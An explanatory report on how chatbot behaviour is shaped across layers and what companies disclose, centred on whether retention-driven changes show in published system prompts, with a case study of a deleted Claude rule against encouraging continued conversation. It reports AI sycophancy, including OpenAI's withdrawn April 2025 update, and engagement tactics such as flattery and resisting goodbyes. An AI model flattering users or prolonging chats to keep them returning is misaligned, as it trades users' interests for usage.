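# Published system prompts and behaviour change logs for consumer chatbots

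## How a chatbot's behaviour is set, and which parts companies publish

Consumer chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok answer people partly under standing instructions that the company writes, and partly from habits that the company trained into the underlying model. Some companies publish a portion of those instructions, and some publish dated notes when a model's behaviour changes. Whether an outsider could tell from these documents that a company had changed a chatbot to bring people back more often depends on where the company made the change. Several layers shape every reply, and a company may fully document a change to one layer but publish nothing about a change to another.

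### From a message to a reply

Suppose someone opens a chatbot app, pastes in a poem written for a sister's wedding, and asks whether it is any good.

The model that writes the answers is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the company fixes in training. The first stage of training, pre-training, teaches the model to predict text. Only the company can replace a model, and building a new one usually takes months. A replacement is also the easiest change to see from outside, because the company announces it, enters it in its release notes (a dated public list of changes to its products or models), and for a big launch usually publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran and the risks it found. Companies also record retirements in their release notes. According to the 11 March 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in ChatGPT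 and automatically moved existing conversations to newer ones. Anyone who returned that day to a GPT-5.1 chat about the poem would have been talking to a different model.

The next stage, post-training, shapes how the model answers people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. Then it has the model write responses to prompts, rates them, and adjusts the weights so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for qualities the company wants, such as being correct, safe or liked by users. OpenAI combines many of these signals, and how heavily it weights each one matters as much as which ones it includes.

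A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a candid reply about the poem scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, and a gushing reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% and approval for 20%, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.58. If the weights change to 40% and 60%, the gushing reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.60. Training would then push the model towards gushing, although nobody wrote an instruction to gush. Real reward schemes are more complicated, but the weights work in the same way.

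Only the company can change a model's post-training. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after it launched the model in May 2024. Companies sometimes publish little about such updates. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update and that its release notes had included too little about the changes.

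Before a release of this kind, the company usually runs an A/B test, in which it gives two versions to different groups of users and compares what they do. OpenAI runs its tests on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The person with the poem may be in such a test without knowing it.

The company places a system prompt, text that tells the model how to behave, before the user's message. Instructions in the system prompt outrank the user's. OpenAI's Model Spec is a behaviour specification, a public document in which a company states how it intends its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks the sources of instruction. "Root" rules come first, and nothing in a conversation can override them. System messages come next, followed by outside developers, users and finally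 guidelines, which context is enough to override. Only OpenAI can issue instructions at the system level, and it acknowledges that users may not be aware of them.

A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) contrasts this with retraining and reproduces edits that xAI made to one of Grok's prompts on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI edited its system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce ChatGPT's flattery, then on Monday began restoring the older model, a slower change that took about 24 hours.

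Companies differ in how much of a prompt edit they make public. Most developers keep their prompts confidential, according to Neumann and colleagues. Anthropic posts dated versions of its prompts. According to its index page, *System prompts*, these apply to the Claude website and mobile apps but not to the API, which developers use to build on the model. xAI posts its Grok prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI promised in the Model Spec to be more open when it changes behaviour significantly through system messages. On 22 January 2026 it announced a "Personality System Prompt Update" that would make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and its release note described the intended effect without giving the new text.

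A published prompt is only part of what the model receives. If the user has switched on web search or file creation, the company adds descriptions of those tools and rules for using them. The entry of 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that carries the English prompt, names such features but contains no tool descriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, praises Anthropic for sharing old prompts as well as current ones, but regrets that it does not do the same for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its products for programming and office work. The company can edit unpublished instructions, which the model receives but the public does not, as quickly as any other text, and the release notes may mark only the launch or removal of the feature.

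Unlike the other layers, memory is partly under users' control. A chatbot with memory carries facts from earlier conversations into new ones, so a user who once said they hate criticism may get gentler feedback on a poem. Users can turn memory on or off and change its contents through conversation, while the company decides what the system stores and when it uses those facts. OpenAI reported that memory had in some cases worsened sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. No public document could show what memory adds for a particular user, so two people can read the same published prompt and be treated quite differently.

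Companies can also insert text during a conversation. Anthropic calls these insertions reminders and sends them when a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) flags a message or another condition is met. Its published prompt lists six, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a long-conversation reminder, which Anthropic adds to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions. The prompt includes the purpose of the long-conversation reminder, but not the purposes of the others or the wording of any. OpenAI's pop-ups, introduced in August 2025 to suggest a break during long sessions, are different because they appear on the user's screen.

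Finally, the company may send the message to a different model from the one the user picked. Anthropic redirects some queries meant for Claude Fable 5 and its successors to Claude Opus 5 as a safeguard, and explains this in the Opus 5 prompt. It says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. OpenAI has used a router to send conversations that show signs of acute distress to models it judges better suited to them. ChatGPT also switches paying users to a fallback model when they reach a message limit. Routing rules can change overnight, and they can affect which personality a user gets. According to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy kept by the aggregator Releasebot, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering on 29 October 2026 for people on its Free and Go plans and for those not signed in. On the Plus and Pro plans, the change reached only the fallback model.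 A Plus subscriber could therefore have received less flattering replies after reaching the message limit than before it.

### Retention, and what counts as a change made for it

Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time. If 1,000 people try a chatbot on Monday and 400 of them use it again on Tuesday, its next-day retention is 40%. It differs from time spent, since a person can return every day for two minutes. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, on the grounds that returning shows the product is useful. People do return to useful things, such as a good dictionary, but they also return to slot machines, so the return rate alone cannot show that a chatbot is useful.

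OpenAI has a commercial interest in how often people use ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team that runs ChatGPT. That October, the team's head circulated a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

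Several habits of speech could plausibly raise retention. Here they are as invented replies to the person with the wedding poem:

- Flattery: "This may be the most moving wedding poem I have ever come across."
- Warmth: "What a kind thing to do for her. I can tell how close you are."
- Closing offers and questions: "Shall I turn it into a toast for the reception as well?"
- Resisting a goodbye: "Before you go, there's a line in verse two you'll regret leaving in."
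- Inviting more talk: "Tell me what she was like as a child. I'd love to hear it."

Each of these behaviours is sometimes appropriate. Someone who has to give a toast may welcome the offer, and warmth is often just good manners. So a reader can't tell much about why a chatbot does one of these things just from seeing it in a reply.

A chatbot's behaviour can raise retention even if nobody designed it to. For example, a user whose poem improves after a sound critique might return a week later with a speech.

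A company can instead select a change because it raised retention. Engineers build several versions of a model, run an A/B test, and keep the version whose users came back most. They may select a flattering version this way without intending to, or without knowing how it differs from the others. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in tests of the April 2025 update, users preferred the winning version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI confirms that it launched the update because of positive signals from those users, despite the doubts of some of its expert testers. It does not single out the return rate, so it is uncertain how much retention counted relative to preference. Either way, the decision rested on test results, which a reader could not have learned from ChatGPT's system prompt.

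A company can also write the aim of keeping users talking as an instruction to the model, for instance "end every reply with a question that keeps the user talking". Of the ways to pursue this aim, only a written instruction can be read in a prompt. By contrast, Anthropic's Opus 5 prompt instructs Claude not to ask users to stay or try to draw out another turn when they signal that they are ready to stop.

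Reading an instruction does not reveal the reason for it, though. A company might tell its model to be "more conversational" because users complained that it was stiff, or because more users returned the next day when it was chattier, and the instruction would be identical. A retention-driven change is one that a company makes or keeps because it raises retention or time spent, including cases where the company publishes the text but not its motive.

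An instruction in a system prompt does not guarantee the behaviour. A prompt may tell a chatbot not to cling to users even though post-training rewarded similar behaviour. Companies work on both prompts and training at once. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the April 2025 episode, OpenAI said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

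### Which document can show which change

A post-mortem is a company's account of something that went wrong. It can give more detail than any routine disclosure, as OpenAI's did when it named the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data behind a new reward signal. A behaviour specification covers a wider range of behaviour, but it describes what the company is aiming for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that this target is roughly zero to three months ahead of the present, that training may lag behind it or teach something inconsistent with it, and that the specification covers the model and not the whole product.

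The table shows the most a reader could expect to learn about a change in each layer from each type of document, assuming the company publishes such a document.

| Layer that changes | Published prompt | Release notes | Post-mortem | Behaviour specification | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The new model's name | Launch and retirement dates | The model at fault | Nothing | Tests and risks at launch |
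| Post-training | Nothing | A phrase about tone or style | The cause, down to a reward signal | The intended behaviour | Test results, mainly for big launches |
| System prompt | The exact wording and date | That an edit took place | That an edit took place, and why | Limits on what a prompt may ask | Little after launch |
| Tool and feature instructions | Names of features | Launch or removal of a feature | The feature's part in a failure | General rules for using tools | Tests of risky features |
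| Memory | That the feature exists | Changes to the feature | Memory's part in a failure | General rules for using memory | Tests, if the company ran any |
| Reminders | Names, sometimes a purpose | An entry, if the company chooses | The reminder's part in a failure | Nothing specific | Little |
| Routing | Sometimes a notice to the model | Some rules, with dates | The routing error | Nothing | A description, if it exists at launch |

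The published prompt gives exact detail on one row of the table but almost none on the row where a change selected for retention would most likely appear. Release notes cover more rows but describe effects in only a few words. A company's commitments about its motives belong in the behaviour specification. In its specification, OpenAI commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to judge which time counts as beneficial, and the commitment does not mention return rates.

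A/B test results have no column because companies do not routinely publish them. They appear mostly in post-mortems, which companies write when users have noticed a change and objected. A change that raised retention and that users enjoyed would not prompt one.

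## Anthropic's published system prompts: what they contain and what they omit

### The archive since 2024

Anthropic began publishing Claude's system prompts in late August 2024, starting with those for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three were dated 12 July 2024, according to *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024). Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, promised on X that the company would log changes to the default prompts on the Claude website and in the mobile apps. VentureBeat reported that AI developers celebrated the decision, which went further than most of Anthropic's rivals had.

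The archive has grown a good deal since. Copes, in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, read all 29 versions that Anthropic had published by then and counted the words in several. The Claude 3 Opus prompt had about 350 words in July 2024, and the Claude Opus 5 prompt had about 3,200 two years later. Prompt length did not rise steadily, though. A Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt from November 2024 had more than 4,100 words, partly because it contained two similar sets of instructions, one for text chats and one for chats with images.

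Anthropic publishes some entries when it launches a model and others when it revises an existing model's prompt. On 19 November 2025, for example, Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 that they need not apologise to people who insult them, a rule that Willison (2025) also quotes from the Opus 4.5 prompt. Anthropic also revises the prompts of models it has replaced. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the model's page, has an entry dated 9 November 2026, almost seven months after the model's launch.

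Anthropic used to keep all the prompts on one long page. On 2 September 2026, Willison found that the company had split that page into an index and a separate page for each model. He mentions in passing that the Haiku 4.5 page contained an original prompt from 15 October 2025 and an updated one from 18 January 2026. His description doesn't include the change he had recorded in November 2025. He may have skipped an entry. If he didn't, Anthropic has removed one, and the archive is less complete than it looks.

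The archive does not cover Claude Code, Claude Cowork or the API. In one edition of its index page, Anthropic says that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Users with web search on are therefore probably getting replies under a somewhat different prompt. The wording also allows for several versions in use at the same time. A company could give half its users a prompt with chattier instructions, track which half came back more often, and publish only the other version, and the archive would still be accurate. No public evidence shows Anthropic doing this.

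### One prompt, block by block

The page for Claude Opus 5 has entries dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The November entry consists of twelve named blocks followed by a single line.

The product information block lists Anthropic's current models and apps, because people ask about them and the model's training ended before some of them existed. In one paragraph, Anthropic explains that it suspended access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. It adds that Claude knows of these events only from this notice. When someone asks about prices or message limits, Claude is supposed to say that it doesn't know and refer them to the support site.

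The short routing block that follows contains a passage from Anthropic's blog, which Claude can quote to people whose query went to Opus 5 instead of a Fable model. The next two sentences set the default stance, which is that Claude helps unless helping would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm, and that a request that is only edgy or uncomfortable does not meet that bar.

The refusal block sets out the exceptions. The child safety rules take up the most space and come before the rules on weapons, malicious code and fiction about real public figures. Anthropic asks Claude to judge a conversation about weapons as a whole and to stop once it amounts to a design, even if each step looked small. Oddly, the block also contains the instruction to let people end a conversation when they are ready.

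Two blocks deal with professional advice. On legal and financial questions, Claude gives people the facts they need to decide for themselves and mentions that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser. The medical block applies only when someone says an over-the-counter medicine is for a child. Claude asks for both the child's age and weight if the person has given neither, looks up the product's label, and reports the dose printed there. If it can't search the web, it doesn't give a dose from memory. Anthropic added this block on 30 October.

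The tone and formatting block covers most of what an ordinary user would notice. Claude should be warm, brief and willing to disagree, and ask no more than one question per reply. In October, Anthropic also told Claude to stop repeating people's words back to them, which can seem rude, and to write plainly, avoiding a list of mannerisms that includes asides between dashes.

The wellbeing block covers people in distress. Claude should put their wellbeing ahead of the task and avoid diagnosing them or agreeing with beliefs that seem to come from psychosis or mania. It should not give calorie counts or exercise targets to someone who shows signs of disordered eating. In October, Anthropic added that Claude should not ask safety assessment questions of someone who may be in crisis, or mirror a person's feelings in a way that makes bad ones worse. Anthropic says elsewhere that it combines model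 training with product interventions for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it names the system prompt as one of two ways it shapes Claude's behaviour.

The block on political balance follows one on reminders, which is described below. When asked to argue for a position, Claude should present the best case its defenders would make and then give the other side. On 9 November, Anthropic added a long paragraph about people who want help deciding how to vote. Claude may arrange each contest around the person's stated priorities and name a candidate who fits them, but it should not name a party or fill in the ballot.

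The last two named blocks cover criticism and dates. The first instructs Claude to own its mistakes without grovelling. The second sets the end of May 2026 as the limit of Claude's reliable knowledge and includes a placeholder for the current date. The prompt ends with a one-line request for reasonably concise answers, which repeats a request in the tone block.

Many of these rules seem to have been written to correct mistakes. Copes suggests that the more specific ones, such as checking whether someone really uploaded a file, come from conversations that went wrong. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares reading a prompt to seeing a strange warning sign and guessing what somebody once did to make it necessary. If rules are written as corrections, a rule might be absent because the company is already happy with the habit the model learned in training.

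### Turning the archive into a change log

Anthropic publishes each prompt in full but does not mark what has changed. To find the changes, a reader has to compare two texts of some 3,000 words, and a person reading them side by side will miss some. Programmers solve the same problem in code with Git, a program that stores successive versions of a file, called "commits". Git can produce a "diff", which shows the differences between any two commits.

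*Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) describes how Willison had Claude Code split Anthropic's page of Claude prompts into separate files in April 2026 and store the versions in order in git. He dated each commit to the day Anthropic published that prompt, so the history looks as if each version had been saved when it came out. In September he replaced this with a fuller system built by Claude Fable 5.1. One set of files follows model families, so the Opus file runs from each Opus model's prompt to the next. Another set follows individual models and shows the revisions Anthropic made between launches.

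A daily automatic job now sends each diff, with the full text of both versions, to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, which writes a few bullet points on the most interesting changes. Willison chose Luna partly because it is cheap, but mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions while they may be influencing it. The separation is incomplete because Fable 5.1 wrote Luna's instructions.

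Those instructions tell Luna to skip routine changes, including new model names and product lists, which is usually sensible. But a summariser that skips product lists could easily miss a change in the Opus 5 prompt. In the entry of 30 October, the product information block lists extra safety measures for Claude Fable 5.1 in biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D", meaning research on language models. In the entry of 9 November, after Fable 5.2 had replaced Fable 5.1, the same sentence mentions only biology and cybersecurity. The entry does not show whether Anthropic removed a safeguard or only shortened the sentence. The change is visible in the diff, so the summaries are best used as an index to the diffs.

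*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Anthropic moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it added an instruction to keep answers focused so as not to overwhelm people. Anthropic also told Claude to make a reasonable attempt at a task when only minor details are missing, without questioning the person first, and deleted a sentence stating that Donald Trump was the president of the United States. The older model had needed that sentence because its knowledge stopped too early, while the new one had learned the fact in training, so a line can be removed from a prompt without changing the chatbot's behaviour.

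Anthropic made larger changes when it moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in September. It told Claude not to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, in whole or in part, unless a lyric or poem first appeared before 1929. Another new rule forbids drawing known characters, even in altered poses or styles. In Anthropic's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner showing a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison tried the same request and got the axolotl, so the published text and the product's behaviour agree on at least one point. According to Luna's summary, the update also removed rules against inviting people to continue a conversation.

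Anthropic dates each entry in the archive but gives no reasons for individual changes, only a general statement on the index page that it updates the prompt periodically to improve Claude's responses. Willison noticed that the lyrics rule appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. He is probably right, but the archive does not mention the lawsuit. The launch announcement does not explain the rule either, since Anthropic's *Release notes* for 1 September 2026 only describe Fable 5.1 in one sentence about coding and knowledge work and refer readers to a blog post.

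In March 2024, months before the archive opened, Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell publicly explained Claude's then-current system prompt in detail. The archive's dated entries include no such commentary.

### Tools, features and the rules for ending a conversation

The biggest omission is probably the tool descriptions. Tools let a chatbot do more than write text, such as search the web or fetch a forecast. The company describes to the model what each tool does, what information it needs and what it returns. A description can also include when to use the tool, which makes it an instruction about behaviour.

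In April 2026 Willison published a list of 23 tools that Claude had reported to him. Most have plain names such as "weather_fetch" and "recipe_display_v0". Two others, "recommend_claude_apps" and "suggest_connectors", seem from their names to let Claude suggest more of Anthropic's products or links to other services. How often Claude does so would depend largely on the tools' descriptions. A company that wanted people to use its product more could write that into a tool description without changing the core prompt.

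Anthropic's published system prompts were already incomplete in May 2025. Willison wrote that month that Anthropic published "most of" its prompts, and he relied on a leak for the Claude 4 models' tool instructions.

Anthropic also leaves out most of the instructions that come with particular features. Instructions can disappear from the published prompts even when the feature remains. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude that it could end a conversation if someone was abusing it, after a single warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt does not mention this tool, so someone reading only the diff might conclude that Claude had lost the ability or that Anthropic no longer wanted it used. Claude can still end conversations. Anthropic's website explains that the user can then send no more messages in that conversation, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from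 there.

When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending chats, the model said it might end one at the user's request, after checking that the user understood the result, or as a last resort against persistent abuse, after several attempts to change the subject and a clear warning. It said these rules came from one of several separate blocks that Anthropic adds after the core prompt, depending on which features are on. It said other blocks cover memory, past chats, web search and citations, and file creation. Willison concluded that crucial parts of the system prompt remained unpublished.

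That conclusion relies heavily on the model's own account of its instructions, which can be wrong. The model may paraphrase, merge two passages, or produce plausible text that isn't in its context. Fable 5.1 could also have learned how to end a conversation in training and then attributed that knowledge to a block of text. The list of 23 tools has the same weakness.

Still, other evidence makes the general picture credible. Anthropic says it publishes one version of the core prompt, for some chats with web search off, and a model cannot use a search tool without some description of it. The Fable 5 prompt contained a rule for a feature that Anthropic still describes on its website, so Fable 5.1 must have got its guidance on that feature from somewhere other than its published prompt. Copies of fuller prompts also circulate. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig,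 2026) examines the latest changes using a public collection of leaked prompts, not Anthropic's archive. All this is good evidence that unpublished blocks exist and of roughly what they cover, but much weaker evidence that any particular sentence attributed to them is accurate. For example, Fable 5.1 described several attempts at redirection before a warning, whereas the Fable 5 prompt asked only for the warning. Anthropic may have added those attempts to the rule, or the model may have made them up.

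### The reminders

The six reminders are a clearer case. Anthropic lists them by name in the prompt (image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder), so readers can tell that the layer exists without asking the model.

The Opus 5 prompt has no rule on song lyrics like the one in the Fable 5.1 prompt, but it does have an "ip_reminder". If "ip" stands for intellectual property, some of Anthropic's copyright rules for Opus 5 may reach the model through it, though only when a classifier has flagged the conversation. An outsider comparing the two prompts would see a strict rule for one model and none for the other, and might wrongly infer that the models behave very differently.

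The long_conversation_reminder is the one that users have noticed most. Its stated purpose is to keep Claude to its instructions, but some users thought it did much more. Fitzgerald reports in *The Long Conversation Problem*, a UX Magazine article, that the reminder's text appeared in the app's display of Claude's thinking. The lines he reproduces tell Claude never to open by praising a question or idea, to evaluate people's theories critically, to give honest feedback even if it is unwelcome, and to look out for signs of mania, psychosis and similar conditions.

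According to Fitzgerald, users complained that Claude would begin a conversation as an enthusiastic collaborator and then turn distant and critical, and people reading the display felt that Anthropic was treating them as possibly unwell. One user told him that every long conversation now became a discussion of the reminder, which made Claude unusable for extended work.

The article is a polemic, and Fitzgerald supports it with his own chats and a few reports from other people. He gives no figures on how many users saw the reminder or how many minded. The mental health line he quotes lists "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality", and the same words appear in the wellbeing block of the archived Opus 5 prompt, so the language is almost certainly Anthropic's. The match does not prove that every line he quotes came from the reminder, because a model may also go over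 its system prompt while it thinks. Anthropic may since have rewritten the reminder, and the archive would not show the change unless the company also changed the reminder's name or stated purpose.

If Fitzgerald's lines are accurate, this reminder discourages flattery and attachment, two of the more likely ways to keep people coming back. Users could tell that something had made Claude colder, and some disliked it. The same mechanism could make a chatbot warmer or more inclined to prolong the conversation after the fortieth message, and fewer people would complain.

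Fitzgerald objects mainly to the text being visible. He argues that safety measures should work out of sight, through training and background systems, so that people never feel watched. His approach would have spared users an unpleasant experience, but it would have left the public with only the reminder's name and a sentence about its purpose.

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly answered the complaints about this reminder. It has commented on another habit that users noticed in long sessions, Claude repeatedly telling them to go to sleep. Anthropic staff member Sam McCallister called this "a bit of a character tic" that the company planned to fix in future models, according to Gadget Review's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep*. He added that Claude often told him to sleep in the daytime. Some users suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut short conversations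 that were expensive to run. An outside expert quoted by Fortune (2026) guessed that a model might use phrases like "good night" as it ran out of room for a long conversation, but said Anthropic would need to do more research to be sure. The plan to fix the habit in future models suggests that it came from training, since Anthropic could have changed a prompt or a reminder the same day.

In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic also promises Claude that it will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions or asks it to act against its values. The promise serves as a warning, because users can type text and present it as Anthropic's. It doesn't rule out a reminder to be friendlier, which would loosen no restriction.

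## One deleted rule against encouraging continued conversation

Anthropic cut an 81-word paragraph from the end of the prompt's wellbeing block between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian edition of the model's page with the prompt in English, includes the paragraph in its 9 June 2026 entry. The paragraph begins by stating that Claude "does not want to foster over-reliance on Claude or encourage continued engagement", and adds that people sometimes need encouragement to find support elsewhere. It then specifies that Claude never thanks someone merely for reaching out, never asks them to keep talking or expresses a wish that they would, and avoids repeating that it is willing to continue.

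Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German edition, has the wellbeing block of 1 September without the paragraph against encouraging continued conversation. Anthropic kept the other rules word for word and added one sentence telling Claude not to agree that self-harm helps. Anthropic therefore removed the paragraph deliberately rather than losing it in a general rewrite.

### How the paragraph came and went

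The paragraph appears in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompt, dated 17 February 2026. It doesn't appear in the Opus 4.6 prompt, dated twelve days earlier, or in the January 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a Spanish edition.

In the Sonnet 4.6 prompt, the paragraph comes at the end of a series of instructions about crises, several of which the Opus 4.6 prompt lacks. Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to offer crisis resources straight away, to avoid questions that might pull a person deeper, and not to endorse someone's reluctance to seek professional help. This context probably explains the odd rule about thanks. Helpline volunteers say "Thank you for reaching out", and a lonely person who hears it from a chatbot might start to use the chatbot as a helpline. But Anthropic did not limit the paragraph to people in distress, so read literally, it also covers someone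 who wants an opinion on a wedding poem.

Over the next seven months the paragraph disappeared, returned and disappeared again. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 lacks it. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), dated 28 May, includes it again, as does the Fable 5 prompt from twelve days later. The table tracks it across these prompts, along with three other rules discussed below.

| Prompt | Date (2026) | Paragraph against encouraging engagement | Rule on users who want to stop | Limit of one question per reply | Ban on words such as "honestly" |
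|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18 January | No | No | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opus 5 | 24 July, 30 October, 9 November | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | No | Yes | No | Yes |

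Breunig and Willison both noticed the deletion in September, when they compared the two Fable prompts. Anthropic had launched Opus 5 without the paragraph more than five weeks earlier, though the previous model in that line, Opus 4.8, had it. During those weeks, the paragraph applied to Fable 5 users except when Anthropic's safeguards redirected their messages to Opus 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The paragraph came back after Opus 4.7, and if it has come back again, it should be in the prompts for Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5.

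In October, Anthropic added rules on safety assessment questions and on mirroring feelings to the wellbeing block of the Opus 5 prompt. Both rules had been in the Opus 4.8 prompt, nearly word for word, but were missing when Opus 5 launched in July. Anthropic did not restore the paragraph on engagement. Whoever revised the block seems to have gone back to the older wording, so by October the omission looks more deliberate.

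A reader could easily miss a deletion like this one. On some pages Anthropic marks changes between two dated versions of a model's prompt, but it marks only new wording. In the January revision of the Opus 4.5 prompt, for instance, Anthropic marked several additions but didn't indicate that it had also removed a paragraph about blank lines around lists.

### What else changed in the same prompts

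Both Fable prompts keep the rule against trying to keep users talking when they signal that they are ready to stop. Anthropic introduced it with Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and shortened it slightly in Opus 4.8. Willison read the new rule as an attempt to make Claude "less pushy".

This rule covers much less than the deleted paragraph did, because it applies only after the user has signalled an ending. If the person with the wedding poem writes "Thanks, that's all I needed", Claude should let them go under either Fable prompt. If they send a revised verse and say nothing about stopping, Claude might answer "Lovely. Send me the next one, I can't wait to see where this goes." Claude should not write that second sentence under the Fable 5 prompt, but the rule on users who want to stop doesn't prevent it.

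Two other changes in Fable 5.1 point towards longer exchanges. Anthropic told Fable 5 to avoid asking more than one question per reply. It removed that limit from the Fable 5.1 prompt, keeping only the advice in the same sentence to attempt an answer before asking for clarification. Anthropic also told Fable 5.1 that it can spread an answer over several turns and let the person know it has more to add.

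The advice on several turns has an ordinary reason. Anthropic asked Fable 5.1 to keep replies brief, and a model that gives short answers needs some way to mention what it left out. A person who wants the whole explanation will still send more messages than before. If Anthropic measured engagement in messages, this change alone could raise the figure without anyone getting more help or pleasure from the chatbot. Engagement measured in minutes could rise or fall, since shorter answers take less time to read.

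The Opus 5 prompt keeps the limit of one question, but since July it has also included a passage that describes Claude as intellectually curious, with instructions to show curiosity, ask specific and relevant questions and keep up a "natural, flowing dialogue". The prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did not have that passage. An instruction to keep a dialogue flowing fits poorly with an instruction never to encourage someone to continue, but the Opus 5 prompt never contains both.

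These prompts don't make it entirely clear what counts as encouragement. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 for the birthday banner from Anthropic's example, Claude ended by offering to add the boy's name or age, or change the colours to match the party theme. Parents might well find that useful, but it also invites another message. Anthropic's sample answer for the banner has no closing question, though its sample answer about a picture-book cover in the same prompt ends with one. A single reply can't show whether Fable 5.1 ends with a question more often than Fable 5 did.

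### Four explanations

Neither the archive nor the release note for Fable 5.1 gives a reason for the deletion, and Breunig quotes no explanation from Anthropic. He calls it "An interesting deletion!" and says he would love to see the data behind it. He suggests that in the best case the deleted paragraph had made conversations end too abruptly, and in the worst case it had reduced use and retention. Anthropic may also have trained the behaviour into the model or moved the rule somewhere the public cannot read it, and these explanations deserve as much attention.

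One possible explanation for the deletion is that Fable 5.1 learned in post-training not to cling to people, which would have made the 81-word paragraph unnecessary. Willison explained another deletion this way, presuming that Opus 4.7 lost a rule against saying "genuinely" and "honestly" because the new model no longer overused those words. But that rule returned in Opus 4.8, was missing from Fable 5, and returned again in Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Breunig took its return in Fable 5.1 as a "hot fix" for a habit that was hard to train out or was reported too late.

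Anthropic appears to write rules like these for the habits of a particular model. Opus 4.8's system prompt has a rule against calling people "sweetheart" that Fable 5's lacks. The paragraph on engagement has a similarly irregular history, which fits the idea that some models needed it and others didn't. If Fable 5.1 didn't need it, that model should rarely invite people to keep talking even with no system prompt, and restoring the paragraph should make hardly any difference. Fable 5 should invite people to keep talking more often than Fable 5.1 when both run without the paragraph.

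**The rule may have caused abrupt endings.** A model that takes "never" too literally might leave out things users want, such as an offer to check how long the poem takes to read aloud. Breunig gives some reason to think this could happen with the newer models. In the same update, Anthropic replaced precise instructions about how many searches to run with a line telling Claude to run as many as it needs, and he suspects the older wording made Claude follow the numbers too literally. The paragraph on engagement would also have conflicted with the new permission to tell people there is more to add.

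If Anthropic deleted the paragraph to stop replies ending abruptly, replies written under it should have stopped short more often, and users should have complained. The fact that Anthropic deleted the whole paragraph weakens this explanation. It could have cut only the prohibitions on inviting people to continue and kept the opening sentences about over-reliance and other sources of support, which would not make replies abrupt.

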